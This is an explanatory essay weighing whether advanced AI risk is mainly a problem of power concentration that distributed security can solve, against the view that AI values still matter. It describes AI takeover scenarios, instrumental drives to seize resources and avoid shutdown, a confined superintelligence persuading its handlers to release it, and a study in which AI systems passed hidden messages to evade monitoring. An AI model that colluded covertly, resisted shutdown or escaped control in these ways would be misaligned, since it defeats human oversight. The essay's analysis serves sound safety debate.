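# Is advanced AI risk mainly a problem of power concentration that security can solve?

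## The claim and the ideas needed to judge it

People who study the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence usually start with the machines' goals. They worry that someone will build a superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms people at almost every intellectual task, and that its goals will be bad for humanity. Much of the field of AI alignment aims to prevent this. A rival view starts with power. Its supporters argue that bad goals are nothing new, and that a person or machine with bad goals becomes a catastrophe only by gaining power that nobody else can match. They conclude that the answer is security, spread across so many independent parties that nobody has to trust any one of them.

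On this view, the danger is unmatched power, whoever holds it. The proposed remedy is distributed security, in which many independent parties hold and run the protections, so that safety does not depend on the good will of any one of them. If the remedy works, giving AI good values becomes unnecessary, or at least much less urgent.

The diagnosis has had several advocates. *Loss of Alignment is not the High-Order Bit for AI Risk*, an online essay, argues that the greatest danger is humans "deliberately using power stupidly, selfishly or both". Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, reaches a similar conclusion by considering the technology a superintelligence could produce. A superintelligence would speed up science, and faster science may turn up cheap ways to kill enormous numbers of people. Nielsen argues that it would then hardly matter whether a human or an out-of-control machine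 used them. *Resilience via fragmented power*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that even a malevolent AI is harmless while its power is small, and that an AI perfectly loyal to its owner is still dangerous if the owner is the wrong person. The post concludes that strategy should aim to disperse power.

A person can accept the diagnosis without accepting the remedy. Nielsen leans toward decentralizing work, including d/acc (Vitalik Buterin's program of speeding up technologies that defend and that spread power), but admits to seeing no complete path by which it would succeed. The 2026 essay *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* also starts from the prospect that AI will confer unprecedented power, but recommends that as few people as possible control the first such systems, because each system might produce new weapons or still stronger AI. These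 writers disagree largely about whether protection can keep up with attack once both sides have powerful AI, a factual question that the diagnosis alone cannot settle.

### How big a gap in power

These writers worry about power asymmetry, which here means a gap in ability so large that one party can impose its will on another without serious harm to itself. Power is always unequal, but ordinary inequality doesn't meet this definition. For example, a large country can outspend a small neighbor twenty to one and still find an invasion ruinous.

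In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, compares advanced AI to 50 million people appearing in one country, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and able to take ten actions in the time everyone else takes one. If a single country's military owned this population and no other country had an equivalent, he writes, the resulting conflict would resemble a war between humans and mice. The leader might also be able to widen the gap, because AI systems already help to build their successors.

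The cost of AI also makes power concentration more likely, meaning that a few people or organizations hold power that the rest of society cannot check. *All Watched Over* (2026) contrasts the computers of the 1970s, which were getting smaller and more widely distributed, with AI systems, which are getting bigger and moving into ever larger data centers. The few parties able to pay for these systems might capture all the economic value they generate.

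### An obedient machine can serve a tyrant

The word "alignment" covers two different aims, and much of the argument in this area comes from confusing them. Intent alignment means making an AI system try to do what its operator wants, whatever the operator's values. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that an AI is intent-aligned when it is "trying to do what you want". An assistant that buys the wrong groceries because it misunderstood the list is incompetent but still intent-aligned, because it was trying to buy the right ones. Value alignment is a more ambitious aim, which is to give an AI system goals and values that are good for people, including people who are not its operator.

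Suppose a president loses an election and orders the army to clear the opposition off the streets. In a human army, the order has to pass through thousands of officers and soldiers, and the plan may fail because enough of them refuse. A central worry in Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) is that a fully automated force, such as an army of autonomous drones, could obey unlawful orders that professionally trained humans would be more likely to object to. Drones that made this president a dictator would still meet the standard of intent alignment, because each would be doing exactly what its operator wants.

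The example also shows how rulers have depended on other people until now. Autocrats have needed soldiers, police and clerks, and Amodei notes that such people often have limits to how inhumane they are willing to be. Obedient AI removes the need for them. Nielsen describes a related mistake, confusing control over a superintelligence with safety from it. In the example, the president's control leaves everyone else unsafe.

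A value-aligned drone army might refuse the order. But somebody had to choose its values, and somebody may be able to change them later. If the president's own staff trained the drones, they might count loyalty to the president as a good value. So value alignment leaves the question of power open and makes it partly a question of who trains the drones.

### Who has power over whom

"Power asymmetry" can mean a few people's power over everyone else, AI systems' power over people, or a small attacker's power over a whole society. These roughly match three dangers that Amodei lists separately: seizure of power, autonomous AI, and destruction by individuals or small groups. They call for different remedies, which is most of the reason it is hard to judge whether security can solve the problem.

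**A few people could gain power over everyone else**, like the president with the drones, or a company or government that alone controls the best AI. Besides weapons, Amodei worries about surveillance that picks out dissenters from billions of conversations, and about propaganda tailored to each person over years of contact.

Spreading AI widely helps here because a rival with comparable AI can counter drones with its own drones and find the holes in its own software before an attacker does. Amodei argues that such countermeasures will work only for someone with comparably powerful AI, so defense comes down to a balance of power. But how far AI spreads matters a lot. Several governments might each have powerful AI and hold one another in check, yet still crush their own populations, who have none.

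**AI systems over people.** Here the AI systems themselves hold the power. *All Watched Over* takes up Amodei's image of "a country of geniuses in a data center" and asks whether the company that owns the data center or the AI would rule that country. AI could take over gradually, without any single event that looks like an attack. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) describe people delegating more and more consequential decisions to AI until they have no realistic way of taking them back.

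Spreading AI across many independent systems may help with this, because some of them can detect and restrain one that goes wrong, much as police officers restrain a criminal without any one officer being all-powerful. *Resilience via fragmented power* proposes a police force of this kind, run as a common project by a society of AIs. The post also warns that AI systems can copy themselves, improve their own design and last indefinitely, and that a group of them might accumulate power together. Power would then be balanced among the machines, with humans left out. *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* points out that having more developers also raises the chance that one of them builds a badly misaligned system.

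A terrorist cell with an engineered virus has no army, no territory and hardly any money, and it cannot govern anyone. By most measures it is far weaker than the society it attacks, and its only advantage is its ability to destroy. *Resilience via fragmented power* counts this as concentrated power too, since a few people hold the means to kill millions. That use of the term is defensible, but it obscures the fact that this danger can grow as power spreads.

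According to Nielsen, the biologist Kevin Esvelt found that a few hundred dollars is enough to retrain an existing open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) to be far more helpful to someone trying to produce pandemic agents. Wide access to a strong model like this weakens a would-be dictator's monopoly, but it also gives a capable assistant to everyone who wants to cause mass death. Anyone who recommends spreading AI therefore has to explain what stops small attackers. Wider access is a sufficient answer only if defenders can do more with AI than attackers can.

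### Ability and willingness

To do serious harm, someone normally has to be both able and willing to do it. Amodei takes this point from an essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy and applies it to biological weapons. Someone with the skill to release a plague probably has a doctorate, a career and a lot to lose, while most people who want to kill at random lack the skill and patience. This mismatch has protected society, but AI could end it by giving everyone a patient, expert tutor.

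The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo came close to having both the will and the ability to kill on a massive scale. By the mid-1990s it had more than 10,000 recruits, Nielsen writes, some of them with scientific training, and its leaders had moved from predicting the apocalypse to trying to cause it. Police later found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people. The cult was willing to kill almost without limit, but it was poor at delivering the poison, and its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway killed 14 people.

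Security limits an attacker's ability to do harm. Vaccines, air filters, software patches and checks on orders for synthetic DNA make attacks harder or less damaging, whatever the attacker's motives. Many of these protections are still weak. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the genetic sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. Alignment instead shapes what an AI system is willing to do when it has the chance.

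Some simple arithmetic shows how the two fit together. Let *N* be the number of people with access to a dangerous capability, *p* the chance that any one of them attempts mass destruction in a given year, and *q* the chance that an attempt succeeds. If the cases are independent, the chance of at least one success in the year is

1 − (1 − *pq*)<sup>*N*</sup>

If *p* is one in a million and every attempt succeeds, the yearly risk is about 0.1 percent with a thousand people and about 63 percent with a million, even though nobody has become more malicious. To bring the risk back to 0.1 percent, defenders would have to stop all but about one attempt in a thousand. These numbers are only illustrative, but in general distributed security has to reduce *q* roughly as fast as *N* rises to keep the risk from growing.

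The same calculation works less well for AI systems. Unlike people, who are raised separately, a million copies of one model share the same training and may well share the same flaw. The copies could then fail together, which might overwhelm a defense that easily handles one rogue copy.

The distinction between ability and willingness also depends on whose point of view we take. A chatbot that refuses to help a terrorist is unwilling, but its refusal also limits what the terrorist is able to do. Alignment can therefore be a form of security, as long as nobody can easily train the chatbot to stop refusing.

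Applied to AI, "willingness" means only what a system will do if given the opportunity. It does not imply hatred or even consciousness. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that catastrophic behavior does not imply malevolent intention. A badly specified objective or a careless decision to deploy a system is enough to cause it.

### Attack, defense and the number of powers

The offense-defense balance is how much an attacker must spend to overcome a defender's spending. Economists and political scientists have modeled it formally. The balance is defense-dominant when protecting is cheaper than attacking, and offense-dominant when the reverse is true. It can differ between fields. Amodei expects attackers to keep the advantage in biology, because a pathogen spreads by itself while people have to organize vaccination and treatment. He is more hopeful about computer security.

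A multipolar world has several powers, none able to dominate the rest. A singleton is a single decision-maker, human or machine, with no effective rival in the world.

Four positions follow from different judgments about these matters. Supporters of distributed security hold that unmatched power is the real danger and that widely shared protection can contain it without anyone having to trust an AI's values. Critics from the alignment side reply that AI values still matter, because powerful AI will itself do much of the protecting. Advocates of nonproliferation, which means limiting who can obtain a dangerous technology, want only a few actors to have powerful AI because they doubt that defense can win against every new weapon. Others treat power concentration as one danger among several. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists it beside deliberate misuse, misaligned systems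 and mass unemployment, each with its own causes. These positions are partly judgments about second-best options. In the 2026 online debate *How risky would it be to make powerful AI…*, about systems that answer to a single person or a small group, one of the two debaters said that both would probably prefer value-aligned superintelligence, or none at all, to either arrangement they were debating.

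## The case for distributed security instead of aligned values

Supporters of distributed security have to explain how people could live safely beside machines whose goals they do not share. In "Prefer Law To Values", a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson answers with an analogy to emigration. He doubts that if you had to move to another country, you would choose one by looking up how its people answer survey questions about their values. You would want a place where you could earn a living, buy good things cheaply and not worry much about theft or violence. If you were retiring, you would care less about earning a living but still want low prices and safe streets.

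Hanson thinks people should choose their future robots in the same way. As long as robots are not vastly more capable than humans, the two can trade, and more capable robots make better partners. Later, people will have few skills to offer and will resemble retirees living on their savings among much more capable neighbors. They will then mainly need the robots to respect their property. Hanson hopes the robots will "use the same law to keep the peace among themselves" as they use with humans. A robot that robbed a human would then break a rule that also protects robots from one another, so the other robots would have a reason to object.

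Values still matter a little on this account. Hanson grants that you might dislike newcomers who crowd your favorite hiking trails, and that newcomers in a democracy might vote to overturn the law that protects you. But he expects peace and trade to matter far more.

Hanson's analogy between living among robots and retiring abroad assumes a working legal system. A retiree abroad is safe because the police and courts can overpower any one neighbor. Hanson explains why people should want to share laws with robots, but says little about what would enforce those laws against a robot stronger than everyone else.

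### A civilization without a ruler

In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* (2017), Peterson, Miller and Duettmann try to supply the missing enforcement. They wrote the paper for the Foresight Institute, a California nonprofit concerned with future technologies. The three later wrote a book on the same ideas, and Duettmann's *Gaming the Future* (2024) is a simplified revision of it.

They begin by arguing that civilization is already a superintelligence, using a thought experiment that Miller and the engineer Eric Drexler published in 1988. In it, you pass problems and rewards through a window into a sealed box. A box of algae and fish will turn light into chemical energy and do little else. A box with a person inside will solve many more problems, and one containing an industrial civilization will solve vastly more. By this measure large companies and states are also superintelligent, and people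 have long experience of living among them.

Civilization has no utility function, meaning a single scale that ranks every possible outcome and that a system tries to maximize. Its billions of people want different things. Yet it serves many of their wants, because much of what people do together is voluntary and they usually agree to a deal only if they expect to gain from it. Such deals tend to be "Pareto-preferred", meaning they make at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Peterson and colleagues say only that civilization tends this way, imperfectly. For example, a factory and its customers may both gain from a sale while the factory's smoke harms people who never agreed to it.

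This picture is a reply to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both feared that the first superintelligence would take over the world and therefore wanted to give it the right goal. In Bostrom's best-known example, someone tells a machine to make as many paperclips as possible, and it converts most of the solar system, including people, into paperclips. Peterson and colleagues accept that such worries are valid. But to write a safe goal for an all-powerful machine, its designers would have to settle what humans really want. Philosophers have argued about that for thousands of years, and the technology would probably arrive before anyone settled it.

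Some proponents of distributed security compare this with a change in political philosophy that they credit to Karl Popper. For centuries people asked who should rule, and the subject advanced once they asked whether there had to be a single ruler. On this view, the search for the perfect goal for a superintelligence returns to the old question and can at best produce a benevolent dictator.

Peterson and colleagues use the United States Constitution as their model for security without aligned values. James Madison and its other designers had to create an institution far more powerful than any individual and staff it with people who would often want to do things the public didn't want. To avoid tyranny, they limited officials' powers and set the branches of government against one another, accepting that government would be slow and awkward as a result. Peterson and colleagues call this "depessimizing",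 as opposed to optimizing. They admit that AI is a harder case, because the founders could draw on a long record of how humans behave in power.

For AI, the idea is to have many systems with different owners and goals, none large enough to dominate the rest. Many goals would lead an AI to want more resources and to avoid being shut down. In a single dominant AI, those wants could be fatal to everyone else. In an AI that could get resources only by trading, they would be no worse than a shopkeeper's ambition. Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, a chapter of the book's earlier version, draws the strongest conclusion, that if AI systems can get what they want only by consent and none can dominate the others, "we need not worry about their goal structure".

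A world of checks and balances may be hard to reach. Checks and balances suit a slow takeoff, in which AI improves gradually and many parties keep pace with one another. But the authors agree with Bostrom that a hard takeoff is more likely, in which one system pulls ahead suddenly and can seize control before anyone else catches up.

Their answer is that anyone able to give the first superintelligence a good goal must have a lot of control over it, and could use that control to stop it from taking over and then spread the technology among many parties. This is a fair point against anyone who assumes that the designers will be able to set the machine's goal but will be powerless in every other respect. However, the plan requires the leading developer to recognize in time that the moment has come, and then to give away an enormous advantage. Everyone else would have to rely on that developer's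 good will, which distributed security is supposed to make unnecessary.

People would also need something to trade. Peterson and colleagues expect human skills to lose nearly all their economic value once AI surpasses them, which would leave most people, who own little capital, with nothing to offer. Peterson and colleagues therefore favor Drexler's proposal for an "Inheritance Day", on which everyone then alive would receive an equal share of the unclaimed resources of space. Most of each share would stay in trust at first, because nobody has experience managing such property. This would provide the retirement income in Hanson's analogy. But a title to a distant asteroid has value only if much stronger parties respect it, so the proposal also depends on enforcement.

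### Programs that cannot overstep

Much of the enforcement would have to happen inside computers, since that is where AI systems run and would do much of their work. When you start a program on an ordinary computer, it usually gets most of your permissions. A card game, for example, may be able to read your letters and delete your photographs, even though it doesn't need to do either.

Under capability-based security, an approach known since the 1960s, a program starts with almost no permissions. To use a file, a camera or a network connection, it needs a capability, which is an unforgeable digital token that identifies one object and permits certain uses of it. If you want a photo editor to crop a picture, you pick the picture in a window that the operating system controls, and the system gives the editor a capability for that picture alone. A malicious editor could ruin the picture, but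 it couldn't open your other files or send the picture to anyone, because it has no capability for those files or for the network.

Under the principle of least authority, a program gets only the permissions its task needs. Foresight Institute writers see the same principle in the U.S. Constitution, which gave each official the least power necessary for the job. The principle is attractive for AI because the limit works whatever the program's goals are. A program without permission to use the network can't use it, even if its goals are terrible.

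All this fails if a program can trick the kernel, the innermost part of an operating system, which issues the capabilities. Peterson and colleagues' best example of a secure kernel is seL4, which is very small and has a formal proof of its security, a mathematical argument that a computer can check step by step. They also report that it withstood an attack by a team of experts assigned to break in, which no other software had done. Gernot Heiser, who gave a seminar on the book's computer-security chapter, Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Cyber Threats*, names aircraft, cars and medical devices among the main uses for such software.

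Peterson and colleagues argue that if the proof is sound, it will hold against an attacker of any intelligence. A superintelligence cannot exploit a flaw that does not exist, just as it cannot find an even prime number greater than two. This is probably the best technical argument for the whole view, because it offers a way for weak parties to be safe from much stronger ones.

But the security proof for the seL4 kernel holds only if the chip underneath behaves as described, and a manufacturer or spy agency could have built in a secret way around the kernel's protections. Peterson and colleagues propose giving each processor its own random layout so that nobody can plan a trapdoor in advance. They estimate that this would reduce performance by at least a factor of ten, and admit that hardly anyone would adopt it. The people guarding an AI could also be a weak point. Bostrom suggested that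 a confined superintelligence might talk its handlers into releasing it. Peterson and colleagues think it implausible that people are that gullible, but they can't rule it out and suggest experiments to test it.

Least authority also protects less as the task gets bigger. A photo editor needs access to one picture, but an AI system that runs a company needs access to its money, staff and customers. The system could do a lot of damage without exceeding its permissions.

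For this reason the authors treat permissions as only one of six ways in which a principal (whoever asks for something) can keep an agent (whoever carries it out) in line. The list comes from work by Miller and Bill Tulloh. Here is how it might apply to a small firm that needs someone to pay its bills:

| Technique | With a human bookkeeper | With an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Select the agent | Check references | Use only a model that has passed relevant tests |
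| Inspect its internals | Hardly possible | Analyze the code and, as far as possible, the model |
| Allow only certain actions | Give access to one account, with a spending limit | Issue a capability for that account alone |
| Explain the request | Give clear instructions | Write a precise specification |
| Reward cooperation | Pay a salary and hold out the prospect of a raise | Pay the supplier only for correct work |
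| Monitor the effects | Audit the books | Log each payment and switch suppliers after errors |

Each technique can fail on its own, but it can also make up for gaps in the others, so combining them may produce a strong system. For example, a spending limit will not stop a bookkeeper from stealing small sums, but an audit might.

Several of these techniques look a lot like alignment research. Testing a model before use and examining its internals both help reveal what it is disposed to do. Peterson and colleagues describe all six techniques as ways to align an agent's decisions with the principal's intent, which comes close to intent alignment by outside means. So the view keeps a form of alignment but not the more ambitious aim of giving any one system values that everybody could safely live under.

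Monitoring also gets harder when the agent can deceive. *Welcome New Players* describes a study by de Witt and colleagues, who gave an AI system bad news about Microsoft that it was not supposed to disclose, but allowed it to talk about the weather. When someone asked whether to invest in Microsoft, the system replied with a remark about clouds on the horizon. The remark would mean little to a human reader, but a second AI system understood the warning and changed its investment advice. *Welcome New Players* points out that human cooperation depends partly on how badly most people lie. AI systems assigned to watch one another could use hidden messages like this one to cover for one another instead.

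### Why safer systems go unused

Even perfect software protects people only if they install it. Peterson and colleagues devote much of their paper to this problem and are pessimistic about it. Most of the techniques for building secure systems have existed since the 1960s and 1970s, but the world has built a multi-trillion-dollar software industry on foundations that nobody can properly secure. They say a security mechanism that costs even 3 percent more than the usual alternative is very unlikely to spread.

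Incentives explain much of this. A new company is more likely to fail from a lack of customers than from an attack, so it spends its money on things other than security. It follows the same security practices as everyone else and relies on attackers preferring bigger firms. By the time it becomes a target itself, it has enough money to manage its insecurity without ever fixing it.

The authors call it wishful thinking to assume, as many people do, that a big enough disaster would change this. After a major breach, they expect frightened managers to put still more money into familiar methods, because these count as best practice and an emergency seems a bad time to experiment.

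They see more hope in what they call a "genetic takeover", in which a new system grows up alongside an old one and gradually replaces it, as personal computers did with mainframes. Cities make themselves safer from earthquakes in a similar way, by requiring owners to reinforce old buildings whenever they renovate. Cryptocurrency may be the best place to develop secure software, because thieves attack constantly and nobody compensates the victims, so weak programs fail early. In 2017 they listed six promising projects, none of which was widely used yet. AI systems that write machine-checked proofs have since reduced the work of verifying software, but somebody still has to install the verified software.

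The objection is more serious for distributed security than for rival plans that need only a few well-run laboratories to take precautions. Distributed security needs millions of firms, hospitals and power companies to act, and most of them have little reason to go first. Peterson and colleagues consider better software for the American electric grid by far their most urgent recommendation, and cite an estimate by the insurer Lloyd's that an attack on the grid could cost up to $1 trillion.

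### Shields that watch one another

Secure computers cannot stop someone from growing a virus in a laboratory. Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats*, another chapter of the book, uses the phrase "small kills all" for the danger that, as technology gets cheaper, fewer people will be needed to cause greater destruction. One possible response is a world government that watches everybody who handles dangerous technology. *Defend Against Physical Threats* rejects this because such a powerful office would attract the people most eager to abuse it, and even good rulers would be targets for blackmail or a coup. It also cites Hanson's warning that such a government could destroy civilization along with itself.

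Some surveillance seems unavoidable, though, and it would have to be extremely thorough to catch a small hidden laboratory. Peterson and colleagues compare three kinds. The authorities could watch everyone, which tends to lead to abuse. Everyone could watch everyone, including the authorities, as the writer David Brin has proposed, which would expose official misconduct but destroy privacy. Peterson and colleagues prefer the third kind, an automatic network that reveals nothing to any human unless the data meet criteria that people have agreed on in advance, called tripwires.

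A bomb-sniffing dog, an example the chapter takes from the researcher Ben Garfinkel, alerts its handler to explosives without revealing anything else about the bag. Software could do something similar with homomorphic encryption, which allows computing on data without decrypting it. A camera system could then report that it had seen a wanted person without disclosing anything about anyone else. William Binney, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, began a program along these lines called ThinThread. It encrypted the data it collected about individuals, and analysts could read a file only after a judge found probable cause to suspect a serious crime. The agency canceled it shortly before the September 11, 2001 attacks and eventually adopted a similar system without those protections.

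That history suggests that the people in charge may not want the restraints even when the technology exists. Detecting leaks is also technically difficult. The other parts of a monitoring network can see when one part attacks somebody, but they may see nothing when it secretly passes on private information. The network would have to prove that it was leaking nothing while keeping its contents hidden, which the Foresight Institute chapter concedes is a high bar.

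An active shield, an idea from Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, adds the power to act. In the version the Foresight authors favor, sensors would look for signs that someone was preparing an attack, such as the manufacture of a weapon. If a tripwire was triggered, robots would step in to stop the attack. Several independent parties would run different parts of the shield, and each part would watch the others as well as the outside world. If one part began to misuse its weapons, the others together could disable it. The designs would be public so that anyone could look for hidden loopholes, and all parties would switch the system on at the same time.

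The 2017 paper describes the result as "an effective monopoly of force", which is an odd goal for people who want to avoid concentrated power. An active shield is still distributed security in one respect. If the design worked, no single operator could misuse the shield, so nobody would have to rely on any one operator's good will. A constitutional state similarly claims a monopoly of force and divides control over it.

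The people whom the shield polices, however, would live under one set of rules, with no rival power to turn to and no means of resistance. Much would depend on who chose the tripwires and who could change them later. A case from cryptocurrency shows why this matters. Ethereum is a network of computers that run programs jointly, so that no single participant can tamper with the results. In 2016 attackers exploited a flaw in an investment fund that ran on it and took about $60 million. Much of the Ethereum community responded by moving to a new version of the system that reversed the theft. Peterson and colleagues, who recount the episode, call this a "terrible precedent" because nobody was supposed to be able to override the rules. Many of the victims were presumably grateful. But if a large enough coalition could rewrite a shield's rules in the same way, it could decide whom to disarm.

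An active shield therefore counts as distributed security only if its operators are independent and stay that way. If they merged, conspired or all ran the same faulty software, the shield would become a singleton with military power. The book acknowledges this risk, describing a "great fear" that an active shield "is itself a permanent military takeover". It still argues for building one, predicting that automated surveillance and robotic enforcement will come in some form and that an attempt without safeguards would be worse.

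The period before the shield was ready would also be dangerous. Engineers could probably design and simulate a shield years before anyone could build it. That would leave time for public scrutiny, but every government would also know the shield was coming. A country that finished first could switch on its own version alone and disarm everybody else. Peterson and colleagues call this a Hobbesian trap, in which each side may attack out of fear that the other will, even if nobody wants a war.

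Suppose a government thinks there is a chance *p* that its rival will deploy first, that losing its independence would do it harm *L*, and that a preemptive war would do it harm *C* but remove the danger. War then looks better whenever *pL* is greater than *C*. If subjugation seems ten times as bad as war, any chance above 10 percent is enough to favor war. The rival can make the same calculation, and once it knows that the government is tempted to strike, it has more reason to strike first. The paper acknowledges that it has no simple answer to this.

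The trap also threatens their opponents' plans. *Welcome New Players* points out that a country on the verge of building an AI singleton would give every other nuclear power a reason to attack it. The others would only need to believe that such a machine was possible, even if it wasn't. A shield that all sides deploy together might avoid provoking anyone, if they could trust one another long enough to build it.

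### Buterin's d/acc

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded Ethereum, has done the most to bring these ideas to a wider public. His program, which *My techno-optimism* (2023) introduced as d/acc, relies much less on robots and force. The essay appealed to people who rarely agree about AI. Rob Wiblin said in an 80,000 Hours interview with Buterin that it might be the only thing that both the investor Marc Andreessen and an account named for its opposition to AI killing everyone had ever shared approvingly.

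Buterin worries both about rulers who use AI and about AI itself. Even a despot cannot attend to every village, as in the old Chinese proverb "the sky is high and the emperor is far away", but AI may remove this limit. Buterin notes that OpenAI served over a hundred million customers with 500 employees, and fears that similar tools would let a political elite of 500, or a board of five, control a whole country. He also writes that nobody knows how to give a machine a goal of loving and protecting humans that will survive unexpected situations. Even a friendly superintelligence might leave people with nothing to do but live as its pets. His long-term alternative is to keep AI as a tool and link it ever more closely to human minds, through brain-computer interfaces and other means, until humans are part of the superintelligence.

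The name of Buterin's follow-up, *d/acc* (January 2025), stands for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". Buterin thinks its two aims, making defense easier and keeping power decentralized, depend on each other. Small communities can govern themselves where defense is easy, as in Switzerland and the uplands of Southeast Asia. Easy attack tends to lead to a war of all against all, which ends when the strongest party takes charge.

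Buterin therefore disagrees with people who want to spread technology regardless of whether it helps attackers or defenders. The best-known enthusiasts for speed are the effective accelerationists, or e/acc, and in 2026 Buterin debated their founder, Guillaume Verdon, who writes as Beff Jezos. Buterin shares their enthusiasm for progress but argues in the 2025 essay that spreading technology does not make it safe, because if attack stays easier than defense, either a catastrophe will come or somebody will offer protection and then rule permanently. Buterin is equally wary of people who want defense under central control, noting that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the Covid virus was airborne, and that research funded by several major governments may have caused the outbreak.

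The 2025 essay imagines a pandemic in 2042 that might have been five times worse than Covid with the technology of 2022. Many buildings already have good air filters, people carry pocket devices that can detect a new virus after a software update, and any modern hospital can make a vaccine from published instructions. About 60 percent of people follow the basic advice to wear a mask when the device beeps and stay home after a positive test. Together with the filters, this is enough that each patient infects fewer than one other person on average, and the outbreak dies away in two months.

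Defenses like these avoid the main problem with active shields. An air filter works without anyone finding the attacker or judging motives, and its owner cannot use it to conquer others. The protection survives if many people ignore the advice, and no central operator can switch it off. Buterin applies the same thinking to AI, which he says could take over by hacking the world's computers, releasing a plague, or persuading people to trust it or to distrust one another. Better computer security would help against hacking, and better defenses against disease would help against a plague. To counter persuasion, Buterin suggests tools that help people judge what they read, such as Community Notes, which lets users of a social network add corrections to misleading posts.

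Buterin found especially compelling the criticism that building the defenses proposed in the 2023 essay might take decades, while some AI researchers expected human-level AI within three years and superintelligence within another three. In the 2025 essay, he proposes two emergency measures in response. The milder one is legal liability, which could fall on the users of AI and the companies that supply it. Buterin also suggests making people liable if an AI hacks equipment they own and uses it to cause a catastrophe. This would directly address the adoption problem by giving hospitals and power companies a financial reason to secure their systems.

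The stronger measure is a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless they received weekly signatures from all three of a set of major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. The signatures would work for all such chips or for none, so no government could exempt its own army. Buterin considers this important because militaries seem the most likely source of an AI disaster. The scheme would still give three organizations a remarkable amount of power, since any one of them could shut down the world's largest AI systems by withholding its signature. Buterin would use the switch only in a crisis and calls both measures temporary stopgaps, because whatever needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in about five years.

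In the December 2025 essay *Balance of Power*, Buterin called for "mandatory diffusion", meaning rules that require companies and governments that pull ahead of everyone else to share control of what they have built. Wider access also helps small attackers, so it matters a great deal whether the air filters and vaccines Buterin proposes are in place before the sharing begins.

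## The case that AI values cannot be left out

Air filters, secure software and shared control limit what a dangerous party can do. Bostrom and Yudkowsky, whose fears the Foresight authors were answering, doubt that any such limits would hold against a superintelligence. If the limits fail, people's survival depends on the machine's values. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made this case for a general audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

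### From a harmless goal to a catastrophe

Thompson (2025) points out in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* that an AI system built to keep a factory clean is far more likely to succeed if it can gather the supplies it needs. It is also more likely to succeed if nobody switches it off. The same is true of a system meant to cure diseases or make paperclips. AI researchers call this the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that systems with very different final goals will tend to adopt the same intermediate ones, such as acquiring resources, protecting themselves and improving their own abilities. Thompson cites several experiments in which even rudimentary systems showed signs of this.

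This would matter less if developers could reliably choose a system's goal. But even if they specify the goal well, training may produce a different one, because training rewards good behavior and a system can behave well for the wrong reasons. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said the book explains this problem by analogy to human evolution. Natural selection favored people who left many descendants, but the desires it produced only roughly match that outcome, and people have since invented contraception.

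A system with the wrong goal could still be harmless if people could stop it. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares think people could not stop a system that was far enough ahead of them in ability, because they would have to anticipate the plans of a much better planner. A casual player facing the best chess program cannot say which move will be decisive, but can be confident of losing. If such systems don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, Soares said, "we tend to die as a side effect". *Resources for Chapter 5*, part of the book's online supplement, adds that people are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem, so an indifferent machine would have little practical reason to keep them around.

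Bostrom wrote in 2014 that existential catastrophe was "a plausible default outcome" of creating superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares are more confident. They consider loss of control the one easy prediction about superhuman AI, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). A Lawfare review of the book calls the thesis unproven, because nobody can yet say how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, or what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. Supporters of distributed security mostly dispute that such an AI would succeed, because what it does to get resources depends on what others will let it take.

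The argument from resource-seeking therefore needs a power asymmetry as well as bad goals. But where that asymmetry exists, the AI's values matter a great deal. The Foresight paper treats any takeover of the world as a worst case, but the blogger Peter McCluskey (2022), in *Cooperation with and between AGI's*, would much rather live under an AI dictator that accurately reflected Vladimir Putin's goals than be dead. Putin, being human, shares a great many goals with everyone else. Most people would survive under an AI with his goals but not under an equally powerful AI that wanted only paperclips.

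### When no machine rules

Critics think people could lose everything even if no AI system became far more powerful than the rest and many systems kept one another in check. Peace among AI systems, they argue, would protect only those whom the systems need or care about.

A reader raised this objection in a LessWrong comment on the AI chapter of *Gaming the Future*, which Duettmann had posted there. Voluntary interaction has been great for humans, the reader wrote, but it has done little for orangutans, who are bad at taking part in human society. Orangutans can do things that people can't, but this has not given them anything to sell. The reader also doubted that people could keep up by joining forces with AI, because a human adds nothing to the best chess programs.

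Loggers still cut down the orangutans' forest even though no country has conquered all the others. McCluskey similarly argues that chimpanzees gain little from a better balance of power among humans. Cats do better, because they have gotten people to feed them and pay their medical bills. But people also cooperate to spay cats, and cats cannot influence that decision.

A more hopeful essay, *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, replies that creatures with conflicting goals, even of different species, have often reached arrangements that avoid catastrophe. That is true, and orangutans still exist, but much of their remaining protection comes from people who like them. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, another part of Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement, observes that animals have only the legal protections that suit human values and tastes. The animals' survival is therefore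 weak evidence that people could be safe regardless of what AIs value.

Unlike orangutans, people have the advantage of being able to talk to AI systems. Guive Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* (2026) cites Katja Grace's argument that humans don't trade with ants mainly because the two can't communicate. If they could, ants might earn a living by cleaning pipes, but a plumber with a cheap robot would still have no use for them.

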